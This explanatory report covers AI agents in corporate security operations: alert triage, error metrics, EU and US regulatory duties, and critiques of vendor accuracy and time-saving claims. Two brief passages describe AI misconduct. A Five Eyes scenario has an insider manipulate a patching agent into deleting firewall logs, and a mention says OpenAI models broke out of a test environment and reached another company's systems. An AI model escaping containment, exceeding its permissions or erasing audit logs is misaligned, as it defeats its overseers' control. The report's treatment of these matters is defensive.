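# AI agents in security operations: how companies should test, limit and oversee them

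## How a security team works and what AI agents take over

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches a company's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts work mostly from alerts, which detection tools send when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and there are usually more than the analysts can look into. Since about 2025, software companies have sold AI agents for this work. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps towards a goal and is connected to tools, such as a log search or a command that disables an account. Some agents only read and advise, while others close alerts or cut machines off from the network without asking a person first. A company that installs an agent gives it decisions that analysts used to make, so the company needs to know what those decisions are before it can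 test or limit the agent.

### One alert, from rule to recovery

Suppose someone tries hundreds of passwords against one employee's account on a company web server. The server logs each failed login. The company's SIEM (security information and event management system) collects this log and the logs from laptops, firewalls and cloud services, so that analysts can search them in one place. A detection rule checks the incoming records for a pattern that an engineer defined as suspicious, perhaps years ago, such as fifty failed logins to one account in ten minutes. If the records match, the SIEM raises an alert before anyone has judged this particular case.

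Alerts like this start most of a SOC's work. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked security staff what triggers a response from their team. The most common triggers were alerts from software on laptops and servers (86%), automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from ordinary users (77%).

The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert. A tier-1 analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to a colleague, who investigates further. Some companies pay an outside firm to do this, often at night, and the firm passes on the alerts it cannot dismiss. Engineers write rules broadly so as not to miss attacks, which makes the decision harder. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for an alert whose rule matched correctly although the activity was legitimate in that company. Of the 1,247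 alerts in the paper's test sample, 433 reported only a successful login to a mail server. Closing a real alert is a much worse mistake than escalating a harmless one, because there may be no second look and the attack goes on, whereas a colleague who receives a harmless alert loses some time but finds the mistake.

A more experienced analyst takes the escalated alert and works out whether any password guess succeeded, what the account did afterwards, and which other machines it reached. If the attack is real, someone has to contain it by isolating the server or disabling the account. That decision often affects other parts of the company, since isolating a server that takes customer orders also stops the orders. Crowley found no standard arrangement for who responds. Some SOCs have their own responders, some bring in other staff when an incident starts, and some companies keep a separate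 response team. In recovery, IT staff reset passwords and rebuild damaged machines, and the owner of the system decides when it goes back into service.

### Fixed sequences and agents

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. The older products are called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), and they run playbooks, which are sequences of steps that a person wrote in advance. A playbook for the login alert might look up the source address in a list of known attackers, lock the account if the address is there, and open a ticket if it is not. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can read in advance everything the playbook can do. But if an attacker uses an address that isn't on the list, the playbook only opens a ticket, whatever else the logs contain. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, part of the manual for its security product,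 lists new situations, missing information and partial failures as the weak points of hard-coded logic.

An agent starts with a goal and a set of tools, and chooses each query based on earlier results. After seeing failed logins from an unfamiliar address, it might search for a successful login from the same address and, if it finds one, check which files the account then opened. Because of this flexibility, two runs on the same alert can take different paths. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide from a seller of attack-detection software, says that playbooks typically fail by leaving silent gaps in coverage, while agents typically fail by reaching a wrong or unrepeatable verdict.

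Many products combine fixed rules with AI agents. In Google's example, a playbook calls the agent, waits for its verdict and then follows fixed branches. A verdict of "true positive" leads to steps such as isolating the machine or blocking the user. A confident "false positive" closes the alert, and a less confident one goes to an analyst. The agent never issues the isolation command, but its verdict determines whether the command runs. By contrast, a Microsoft agent that helped managers review access rights used a fixed scoring formula to produce the recommendation and a language model only to explain it. Buyers learn little from the word "agent", so they have to ask which decisions the model makes.

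### One investigation, step by step

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) describe every stage of an investigation much like the password case above in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They say their system is not yet a proper agent because its stages run in a fixed order, but the model chooses what to look for within those stages.

The alert's only text was "Suspicious behaviour". A standard query added the number of events and alerts in the network log and the addresses that appeared most. The model used this to plan its search. It could pick up to four ready-made queries, write one database query of its own, and choose keywords for searching the plain-text login records. Ordinary program code then ran the plan, limited to read-only queries, a set time window and a handful of rows per answer. A second call to the model summarised the results, which included 286 failed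 logins for a user named daryl, all from one address. A third call gave the verdict "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9. It could have sent the case back for one more round if the evidence had been too thin.

Four models that were given only the alert and the overview never recognised the attack in 100 runs each. When they followed the full procedure and gathered evidence, they recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs. The case also shows why an analyst would look up the machine and the user before acting. The address 127.0.0.1 is the one a computer uses for itself, so a scheduled job on the server with an outdated saved password could leave a similar trail. Only the other evidence, such as malformed web requests, points to an intruder.

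Commercial agents also do that lookup. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the company's agent checks addresses and files against records of known threats, finds when a machine or user first appeared on the network, and reconstructs which program started which. It then decides what else to search for. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average. Kohgadai (2026) estimates in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* that people take about 75 minutes on average. That survey was done for Prophet Security, which sells a competing agent. Google's agent is fast partly because it ends an investigation early if it rates the alert as low risk at first sight, so it gathers the least evidence on the alerts it dismisses fastest.

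The last step is to act. The Norwegian system only recommended an action, which was to reset daryl's password and require a second login factor. Microsoft sells a triage agent that resolves false alarms itself. What an agent can do also depends on the account it runs under. Microsoft lets customers give some agents their own identity or connect them to an employee's account. An agent connected this way can see and change everything the employee is allowed to.

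### Other security tasks that companies give to agents

Agents also do security work outside the SOC, and there a mistake does a different kind of damage.

For patching, Microsoft offers an agent that ranks software vulnerabilities by risk so that staff know which to fix first. If it ranks one too low, a known vulnerability stays unpatched for longer. An agent that also speeds up patch installation can spread a faulty update before anyone notices that it crashes machines.

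Access reviews are periodic checks of whether each employee still needs each permission. Wrongly approving a permission leaves a former employee, or someone who has stolen their password, with access, while wrongly refusing one stops someone from working. Microsoft withdrew its access review agent in March 2026, after feedback from customers who had tried it. Password resets are riskier, because attackers pose as locked-out employees, and an agent that is fooled gives them access to the account.

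A single wrong setting can weaken every laptop in a company or lock out the whole workforce. Microsoft has one agent that turns written instructions into device settings and another that assesses proposed changes and recommends what to do with them. A third looks for users and apps that no access policy covers and proposes a fix, which staff apply with one click, and that click is the only check on the fix. A bad code edit can also put a new vulnerability into a product that customers install.

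Harm from an agent's mistakes takes longest to surface in compliance evidence, the records a company uses to show an auditor that its safeguards work. If an agent collects the wrong log, or describes a safeguard as active when it has been switched off, the company can pass its audit and discover the error only after a breach.

### Measuring triage

We can measure how well an agent triages alerts by counting its right and wrong decisions. The table shows these counts for a hypothetical agent, given the same mix of alerts as in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, with 225 from an attack and 1,022 harmless.

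| | Sent to a person | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 180 | 45 | 225 |
| Harmless alerts | 102 | 920 | 1,022 |
| All alerts | 282 | 965 | 1,247 |

Five measures follow from these counts:

- Miss rate, or false-negative rate: attack alerts closed, divided by all attack alerts. 45 / 225 = 20%.
- False-escalation rate: harmless alerts sent to a person, divided by all harmless alerts. 102 / 1,022 = 10%.
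- Precision: attack alerts sent to a person, divided by everything sent to a person. 180 / 282 = 64%.
- Investigation load: everything sent to a person, divided by all alerts. 282 / 1,247 = 23%.
- Share of closed alerts that were truly harmless, or negative predictive value: 920 / 965 = 95%.

An agent that closes every alert has an investigation load of zero and never escalates a harmless alert. Of the alerts it closes, 82% are truly harmless (1,022 / 1,247), which may look respectable, but its miss rate is 100%. Companies therefore can't judge an agent by a fall in the number of alerts that reach people unless they also measure its miss rate.

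Rare attacks distort the figures further. If only 10 of a SOC's 10,000 alerts were attacks, the agent in the table would send people 8 real ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 64% to below 1%, even though it judged alerts equally well. Of the alerts it closed, 99.98% would be harmless, compared with 99.9% for the agent that closes everything, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

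Even the miss rate can mislead, because it counts alerts and one attack can set off hundreds. All 225 attack alerts in the sample came from a single four-day campaign. Of these, 220 showed the attacker only probing the website, and two showed the attacker gaining administrator rights. An agent that missed only those two would have a miss rate under 1%.

### How many companies use them

Estimates of adoption run from 1% to 79%, mainly because some count any AI tool and others count only AI agents. The highest comes from Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, which sells security training. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration tests, sponsored the survey. It found that 79% used some AI or machine-learning tool (pasting a log entry into a chatbot counts), but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The lowest estimate comes from Gartner, which sells research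 and advice to technology buyers and vendors. Gartner put the market penetration of AI agents for SOCs at 1% to 5% in June 2026, according to Vectra AI.

Surveys paid for by companies that sell such agents fall in between. A Ponemon Institute survey for Crogl found that 57% of organisations with a SOC had deployed AI in it (TechSpective, 2026). Prophet Security's survey of 250 people put the share at 40%, with another 56% evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone AI put the share in full production at 39%, according to *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026).

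The same three sponsors also measured the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the problem their products address, and their results differ widely. Prophet found 28% and Dropzone 55%. CIO Dive reports that Crogl found companies investigate only 37% of alerts, which leaves 63%. Because the figures vary so much, a company would do better to count its own uninvestigated alerts.

Most teams that use AI agents supervise them closely. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of the roughly 100 teams that already run AI have a person review every verdict before the alert closes. About 43% let the AI carry out at least low-risk actions alone, and none gives it full autonomy.

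Survey answers on whether the agents help depend on the question asked. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that 97% of 500 surveyed professionals described positive outcomes. Rapid7, which sells security software and services, commissioned the survey from the research firm Omdia. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a survey of about 200 SOCs for SOC-CMM, a model that SOCs use to grade their own maturity. In that survey, 10% said that AI had brought excellent value and 19% good value, while 71% chose "some" or "none". Both results can be true, since a team that got a little value from its agent can truthfully report a positive outcome.

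## What laws and official guidance require

The EU has no law specifically for AI agents that do security work. Companies there must follow general laws on AI and cybersecurity, and banks and insurers must also follow laws on technology risk. Detailed guidance on agents comes mostly from government agencies, and most companies are not legally required to follow it. A vendor that advertises its agent as "compliant" could be referring to a law or to guidance, so a buyer should ask which one, and what record shows that the agent meets it.

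### When the AI Act treats a security agent as high-risk

The AI Act, an EU law in force since August 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission, an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs outside certification, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. SOC agents are rarely part of such products, so whether they are high-risk usually depends on Annex III. Two of its entries, on critical infrastructure and employment, could cover security work.

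The infrastructure entry covers AI that serves as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI used only for cybersecurity in an electricity company's SOC would probably fall outside the entry, because recital 55 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) follow the recital. The Commission interprets a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents injury or damage to property. Its examples of systems outside the entry include a decoy that neutralises intruders in real time and a tool that helps detect unauthorised access. The Commission's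 *Critical Infrastructure* page gives AI that controls the fire alarm in a cloud data centre as an example inside the entry. The draft also limits the entry to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

An agent that triages alerts on an office network is therefore not high-risk under this entry, even at a power company. The answer is less clear if the agent can act on machines that control physical equipment. For example, an agent at a waterworks might wrongly conclude that an intruder has taken over the computer that regulates the chlorine, and isolate it. The agent's purpose is cybersecurity, but the Act's definition of a safety component also includes one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept those words and added that AI systems whose malfunction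 would endanger health and safety do qualify. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and the Commission's draft came out two months before the amendment. A company can largely avoid the problem by giving the agent no power over such machines. Otherwise it should get a legal opinion and keep it on file.

The employment entry is more likely to matter in an ordinary SOC. It includes AI intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of persons" at work, as worded in *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Every SOC agent reads records of what employees do, so whether the entry applies depends largely on what the agent is for. The European Commission has published worked examples, but I don't think any of them is close to a security tool.

 

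In one example, a courier company's system checks parcels for wrong labels and unexpected routes and alerts the employee in charge. The entry does not cover this system because any monitoring of staff is incidental. In another example, a law firm's system that scores its lawyers on billing hours and email response times, then allocates work by score, is high-risk.

By analogy, the agent in the password case investigates whether someone broke into daryl's account and monitors daryl only incidentally. An agent that scores every employee for suspicious behaviour is much closer to the law firm's system, especially if managers use the score in disciplinary cases. A company can also move a harmless agent towards the high-risk category by asking it to rank staff who click on phishing links and sending the ranking to the HR department.

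Having a person review every verdict would not change the classification, as *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the law firm blog Data Protection Report, points out. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the European Commission does not count a specific recommendation on a case as preparatory. A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their behaviour or reliability, cannot be exempted.

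Repurposing an agent can also make a company responsible for the vendor's duties. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as performance management, becomes a provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original vendor must then supply technical documentation and explain known failure modes, unless it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. Buyers should check for this prohibition before they connect an agent to HR data.

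### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The duties for systems listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. The European Union amended the law to postpone them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors may replace the language model inside an agent several times a year, and the amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

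Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for contrary evidence. An "approve" button would probably not be enough if the analyst can't see which logs the agent searched.

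Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. The 2026 amendment left both articles unchanged. An auditor would expect to see the overseers' names and training records, the logs, the notice to staff, and preferably a record of someone overriding the agent. The fine for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

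Most SOC agents will not be high-risk, so the Act requires little of companies that use them. Article 4 applies to every AI system. Since July 2026 it has required companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training records for the analysts who work with the agent are the obvious proof. If the agent sends messages to employees, for example to ask whether a login was theirs, its provider must generally make sure they know they are dealing with an AI. The company must also comply with data protection law, since login records and emails are personal data.

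### Cybersecurity duties that apply whatever the tool

For most companies, the binding rules that most affect a SOC come from cybersecurity law, which applies whether an analyst, a playbook or an agent triages an alert.

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Member states turn it into national law, so details vary by country. Article 21 requires risk management, including incident handling, access control, supplier security and procedures for assessing whether the safeguards work. Management must approve these measures and oversee them. The directive's preamble encourages the use of AI to detect attacks, but the articles contain no separate rules for it. A company that adds an agent should therefore include it in its risk assessment and in the tests of its safeguards, and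 review the agent's vendor as a supplier.

Article 23 requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If an agent classifies activity as malicious at 2 a.m. and nobody reads the verdict until 9 a.m., the directive does not settle which of those times counts as when the company became aware. The company should record both times and plan for the earlier one. An agent's mistake can also be reportable. If an agent isolates the servers that a hospital needs to admit patients, the disruption may be a significant incident even without an attacker.

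Banks, insurers and most other financial companies follow DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It replaces the corresponding NIS2 duties and is more specific about testing. All but the smallest financial companies must test every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year. Those that regulators select must also let hired experts imitate real attackers on live systems, normally every three years. A bank that lets an agent contain attacks on its payment system will find it hard to argue that these testing requirements don't cover the agent. To prove compliance, the bank needs test reports and evidence that it fixed the problems they found.

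DORA also sets shorter reporting deadlines. A company must send the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must also keep a register of its technology service contracts, which would include one for a cloud-based agent. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must provide for audits and an orderly exit. Many vendors rent their language model from another company, so the bank may need to examine that subcontractor too.

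### NIST's unfinished rules for agents

In the United States, the most detailed work on security controls for AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists hundreds of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must use it, but it is voluntary for most private companies unless a contract requires it. NIST is now writing "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to a particular technology. According to its *COSAiS Use Cases* page, NIST selects controls, modifies them for the technology's risks, adds guidance, and fills in values that the catalogue leaves blank.

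NIST proposed five control overlays in August 2025. One covers a single AI agent and another covers several agents that work together, such as one that triages alerts and passes cases to another for investigation. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, both were still only proposed use cases on 20 October 2026. The overlay for predictive AI was the furthest along, and NIST had released an annotated outline of it in January. Nobody can yet comply with a NIST overlay for agents, so a vendor that claims to comply has at most followed the plans for one.

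According to that page, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directed US departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST did not change earlier documents, so anyone looking for the guidance has to search under both names. The new name does not indicate how capable the systems are.

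NIST's Cyber AI Profile is voluntary guidance that applies the institute's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The second of these is the closest to SOC work. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on the Profile in January 2026, and a fuller draft is due to follow. A company that cites the Profile should therefore give the version and date.

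Companies don't have to wait for the overlays, because many existing controls already fit agents. Control AC-6, least privilege, allows users only the access they need for their assigned tasks, and its text extends this to "processes acting on behalf of users". A company could apply it to an agent that triages the password alert as follows:

- The agent gets its own account, which can read login records, web logs and the list of machines. It cannot read employees' mail, change logs or disable accounts.
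- If an analyst approves a containment action, the agent receives permission for that one account or machine, and the permission expires after a few minutes.
- The company reviews the agent's permissions every three months and whenever the vendor adds a tool. AC-6 leaves the interval for the company to set.
- The system logs each use of a privileged function in a place where the agent cannot write.

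The company would prove this by keeping an export of the permissions, the dated reviews and the log. It could also record a test in which it instructs the agent to disable a test account and the system blocks the attempt. An agent that runs under an administrator's account, which some products allow, would fail the control however well it triages.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The fullest official guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI agents in general.

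The agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity, the narrowest possible permissions, and short-lived credentials for privileged actions. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. In one scenario that illustrates the risk, a company gives an agent that installs software patches broad permission to write to its file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the IT group that should control such actions.

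The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, in advance. They say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. They advise companies to classify each action by its likely impact and reversibility. Requests to delete logs should wait for a person's review, and in uncertain cases the agent should stop and escalate by default. A company can show that it follows this advice with a list of classified actions, settings that enforce the list, and a record of who approved what.

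The agencies also recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this would rule out much of what SOC agents do, since the logs are sensitive and disabling the wrong account can stop someone's work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to another company's systems. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and advised companies to start with lower-risk uses, then add autonomy as their assurance measures mature. The two documents are consistent if "low-risk" describes where a company starts. On that reading, a company could reasonably start with an agent that only gathers evidence for an analyst, provided that it protects the logs the agent reads. Letting an agent disable accounts on its own from the first day would go against both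 documents.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Vendors often respond to questions about AI risk by presenting a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside auditor checks these and issues the certificate, normally for three years with yearly follow-up audits. Certification is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract.

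The certificate shows that the organisation had a working management process, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit, but not that an agent recognises attacks, resists manipulation or complies with the AI Act. A vendor could hold a valid certificate and sell an agent that misses 20% of attacks, as long as it had assessed and documented the risk. Buyers should check that the scope includes the product they want. They should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor applies and its reasons for leaving others out. The vendor's certificate also doesn't cover how the customer sets up the agent.

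### What companies must decide for themselves

None of these texts sets a maximum miss rate for a security agent, the number of past incidents a company should test it on, or the share of its closed alerts that a person should recheck. The closest to a maximum miss rate is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or withdraw an agent's autonomy, but give no threshold. They also warn that existing evaluation methods are too immature to reliably validate an agent's security. A company therefore has to choose its own limits, write down its reasons, and have both signed by someone with the authority to accept the risk.

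| Duty | Source | Binding or voluntary | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | AI Act, Article 4 | Binding for every AI system | Dated training records |
| Build in human oversight and a way to stop the agent | AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on providers from 2 December 2027, if high-risk under Annex III | Instructions for use; a demonstration of override and stop |
| Assign overseers, monitor, keep logs, inform workers | AI Act, Article 26 | Binding on deployers from 2 December 2027, if high-risk under Annex III | Named overseers; six months of logs; notice to staff |
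| Manage cyber risk, including suppliers | NIS2, Article 21 | Binding in the listed sectors, through national law | Risk assessment that names the agent; management approval; supplier review |
| Report significant incidents within 24 hours, 72 hours and a month | NIS2, Article 23 | Binding in the listed sectors, through national law | Times of verdict and human reading; copies of reports |
| Test critical systems yearly, report major incidents, register suppliers | DORA | Binding for financial companies | Test reports and fixes; incident reports; register and contracts |
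| Limit access to what the task needs | SP 800-53, control AC-6 | Binding for US federal agencies, otherwise mostly voluntary | Permission export; dated reviews; a refused test action |
| Apply controls adapted to agents | NIST overlays | Voluntary for companies; agent overlays not yet written | None possible yet |
| Use AI safely in cyber defence | Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary | A comparison with a dated version of the Profile |
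| Get human approval for high-impact actions | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Voluntary | Classified list of actions; approval log |
| Run an AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Certificate with its scope; statement of applicability |

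## Checking a vendor's claims about accuracy and replacing staff

Because no law or standard sets a maximum miss rate, vendors can choose which results they publish. Their sales pages typically give an accuracy figure in the high nineties and a number of hours saved. To judge such a figure, a buyer should ask what the vendor counted, how it determined the right answer, whose alerts it used, and whom it compared the agent with. Buyers can sometimes find the answers in a footnote or work them out with a little arithmetic.

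### What "accuracy" means on a sales page

CrowdStrike (2025), which sells software that detects attacks on laptops and servers, advertises an agent that triages alerts with "over 98% accuracy". A footnote defines accuracy as the share of decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts, who monitor customers' systems as a paid service. Elsewhere CrowdStrike calls the same figure an "agreement rate", which is a better name because a case counts as correct even if the analyst and the agent both wrongly close the alert. CrowdStrike trained the agent on this team's past decisions, so the figure mainly shows how well the agent imitates them. If 2% of alerts were attacks, an agent that closed every alert would still agree with perfect analysts 98% of the time.

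Rapid7's *Speed, Scale, and Immediate Action with Agentic AI Workflows for MDR* gives an even higher figure, "99.93% AI triage benign disposition accuracy". It covers only harmless verdicts, so it is probably the share of alerts closed as harmless that really were. Suppose that 10 of a SOC's 10,000 alerts are attacks and the agent closes 9,000 alerts as harmless. At 99.93%, about six of the closed alerts would be attacks, so the agent would have missed about six of the ten. Rapid7's agent may miss far fewer, but readers can't tell from the published figure.

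Intezer, another seller of agents, advertises 98% verdict accuracy and says fewer than 2% of alerts reach the customer's team. It gives no method for either number. In a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, these rates would mean 20 wrong verdicts and fewer than 20 alerts for people to look at. If half of the wrong verdicts were attacks that the agent had closed as harmless, the company would miss ten attack alerts a day. A buyer should ask for the four counts behind any percentage: attacks escalated, attacks closed, harmless alerts escalated and harmless alerts closed.

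The meaning of a claim about how much work an agent automates depends on the verb used. Torq's *The AI SOC Analyst That Offloads 90%+ of Tier-1 Cases* credits the research firm IDC with the estimate that Torq's product eliminates over 95% of first-level analysts' workload. It also quotes the security chief of Carvana, a car dealer, as saying that Torq "handles 100%" of the company's first-level alerts. A vendor could say that an agent handles an alert even if it only looks up the user's job title and passes the case to an analyst. The useful number is the share of alerts that the agent closes without a person, together with its miss rate.

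### Hours and analysts saved

CrowdStrike says its agent saves customers more than 40 hours of work a week on average. According to a footnote, the company calculated this by multiplying the number of alerts the agent triaged by five minutes, its own team's estimate of how long one alert takes. Forty hours therefore represents 480 alerts. CrowdStrike did not time customers' analysts before and after they got the agent.

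Estimates of time saved depend heavily on how many minutes an analyst is assumed to spend on each alert. Burke (2025), in *7AI Saves 34 Analyst Years in 80 Days*, reports that his company's agents investigated 178,000 alerts and saved 68,000 hours, or 34 years of an analyst's work, worth $3.4 million. That comes to 23 minutes per alert, 2,000 hours per analyst-year and $50 per hour. With CrowdStrike's five minutes per alert, the saving would be about 15,000 hours, or seven analyst-years.

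Darktrace claims on its product page, *Cyber AI Analyst*, that the software gives a SOC "the equivalent of 30 extra analysts" and saves 50,000 hours a year. That is 1,667 hours per analyst, close to a full-time year, so the two figures probably describe the same saving in different units. Darktrace adds that the software investigates alerts the team had no time for. That can be very useful, but investigating an alert nobody would have opened doesn't save the company any time. None of these vendors' totals is a count of people a customer no longer employs.

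### A trial with 148 analysts

Testing whether agents help requires giving people the same cases with and without one. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, did this in July and August 2025. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to two groups (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). One group used an agent from Dropzone AI. The other used Amazon's and Microsoft's ordinary security tools, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

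Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to a storage folder in Amazon's cloud and the other about failed logins to Entra, Microsoft's login service. An answer counted as accurate if the participant correctly judged whether the case needed further action. The table combines the accuracy figures from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) with the times from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

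| | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon storage alert: accurate | 97% | 68% |
| Amazon storage alert: average time | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Microsoft login alert: accurate | 85% | 63% |
| Microsoft login alert: average time | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |

These differences are large and, if the two groups were about the same size, unlikely to be due to chance. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the better analysts all ended up with the agent. The summary on the page for the Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), gives "22–29% higher accuracy", which means percentage points. Virtualization Review printed 86% and 81% for the group without the agent, which doesn't match the Alliance's own figures, so a buyer should get the numbers from the original report.

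The Alliance also checked each answer for seven steps that an expert would take. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% without the agent and by 16% with it. The Alliance attributes the drop to fatigue. The agent may well have reduced fatigue, since the people using it had worked for about an hour and a half by the end, compared with about three hours for those without it. But the second alert was also a different kind of case, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

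Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the agent did not create false assurance. I read it less favourably, because both groups were this confident even though 15% of the assisted analysts and 37% of the others got the login alert wrong. An analyst's confidence in a verdict is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

The study did not directly test whether agents can replace analysts, since a person made the final judgement in every case and no group had the agent working alone. It did not test triage either, because both alerts had already been escalated. Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study* acknowledges this, but also says that agents "completely automate Tier 1 triage", for which the study provides no evidence. Two alerts are also too few to represent a SOC's work. More groups would have helped, as in Microsoft's trial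 of a phishing agent, where some analysts did not know that the agent had ordered their queue.

Accounts of the funding differ. The Alliance says that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on its content, and that the Alliance's own researchers analysed the data. Dropzone says on one web page that it commissioned the study, but its press release calls the study "independent" (Dropzone AI, 2025). Participants had rated their attitude to AI at 8.3 out of 10 before they started, yet Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*, the report's download page, says that "94% of skeptical SOC analysts became AI advocates" and promises "No vendor spin". Sponsorship doesn't make the measurements wrong, but buyers should read the study itself and not the sponsor's summary.

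### A benchmark that Amazon built for its own agent

Benchmarks can test an agent without a person's help. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent detected 97.1% of true attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms across 794 cases. Amazon Web Services, where the researchers work, built both the agent and the benchmark.

The team started with 129 patterns from Amazon's own records of security incidents. For each one, its software set up a small cloud environment, carried out the attack from a separate account and kept the resulting logs. A language model then produced variations with different names, regions and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of them as unrealistic or lacking detail. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a folder a company made public on purpose. Comparing an agent's answers with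 these labels is a more reliable test of accuracy than comparing them with the decisions of analysts, who may have been wrong, because the team staged the cases and knew the right answers. Two engineers also checked each label.

The benchmark also tests whether an agent investigates at all, since an agent could otherwise score well by learning that certain kinds of alert are usually real and repeating the alert's text as its evidence. For this test, the engineers listed facts that an agent can find only by searching the logs, such as which folders an intruder opened with a stolen password. In the attack cases, the agent found 41.9% of these facts. It can evidently reach the right verdict while missing more than half of what a responder would need to know.

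The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, a miss rate of 2.9%, and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases, a false-escalation rate of 26.6%. Attacks made up 60% of the test, far more than in an ordinary alert queue. In a SOC where 10 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, an agent with these rates would flag about 10 attacks and 2,660 harmless alerts.

Some of the published results contradict each other. The paper's false-alarm rates for each type of attack imply about 100 wrongly flagged cases in total, not 85, which would put the share of rejected false alarms at 69%. The paper also reports that the agent made at least three new findings in 64.6% of attack cases and at least five in 68.4%, which is impossible because every case with at least five findings also has at least three.

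The comparison with people is even weaker. Begimher and colleagues write that experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. They took these ranges from general "SOC operational data", and no analyst worked through the 794 cases. It's also unclear how anyone could calculate the detection rate from daily operations, since a missed attack often leaves no record. If the agent's rejection rate is really 69%, it is slightly below the human range instead of inside it.

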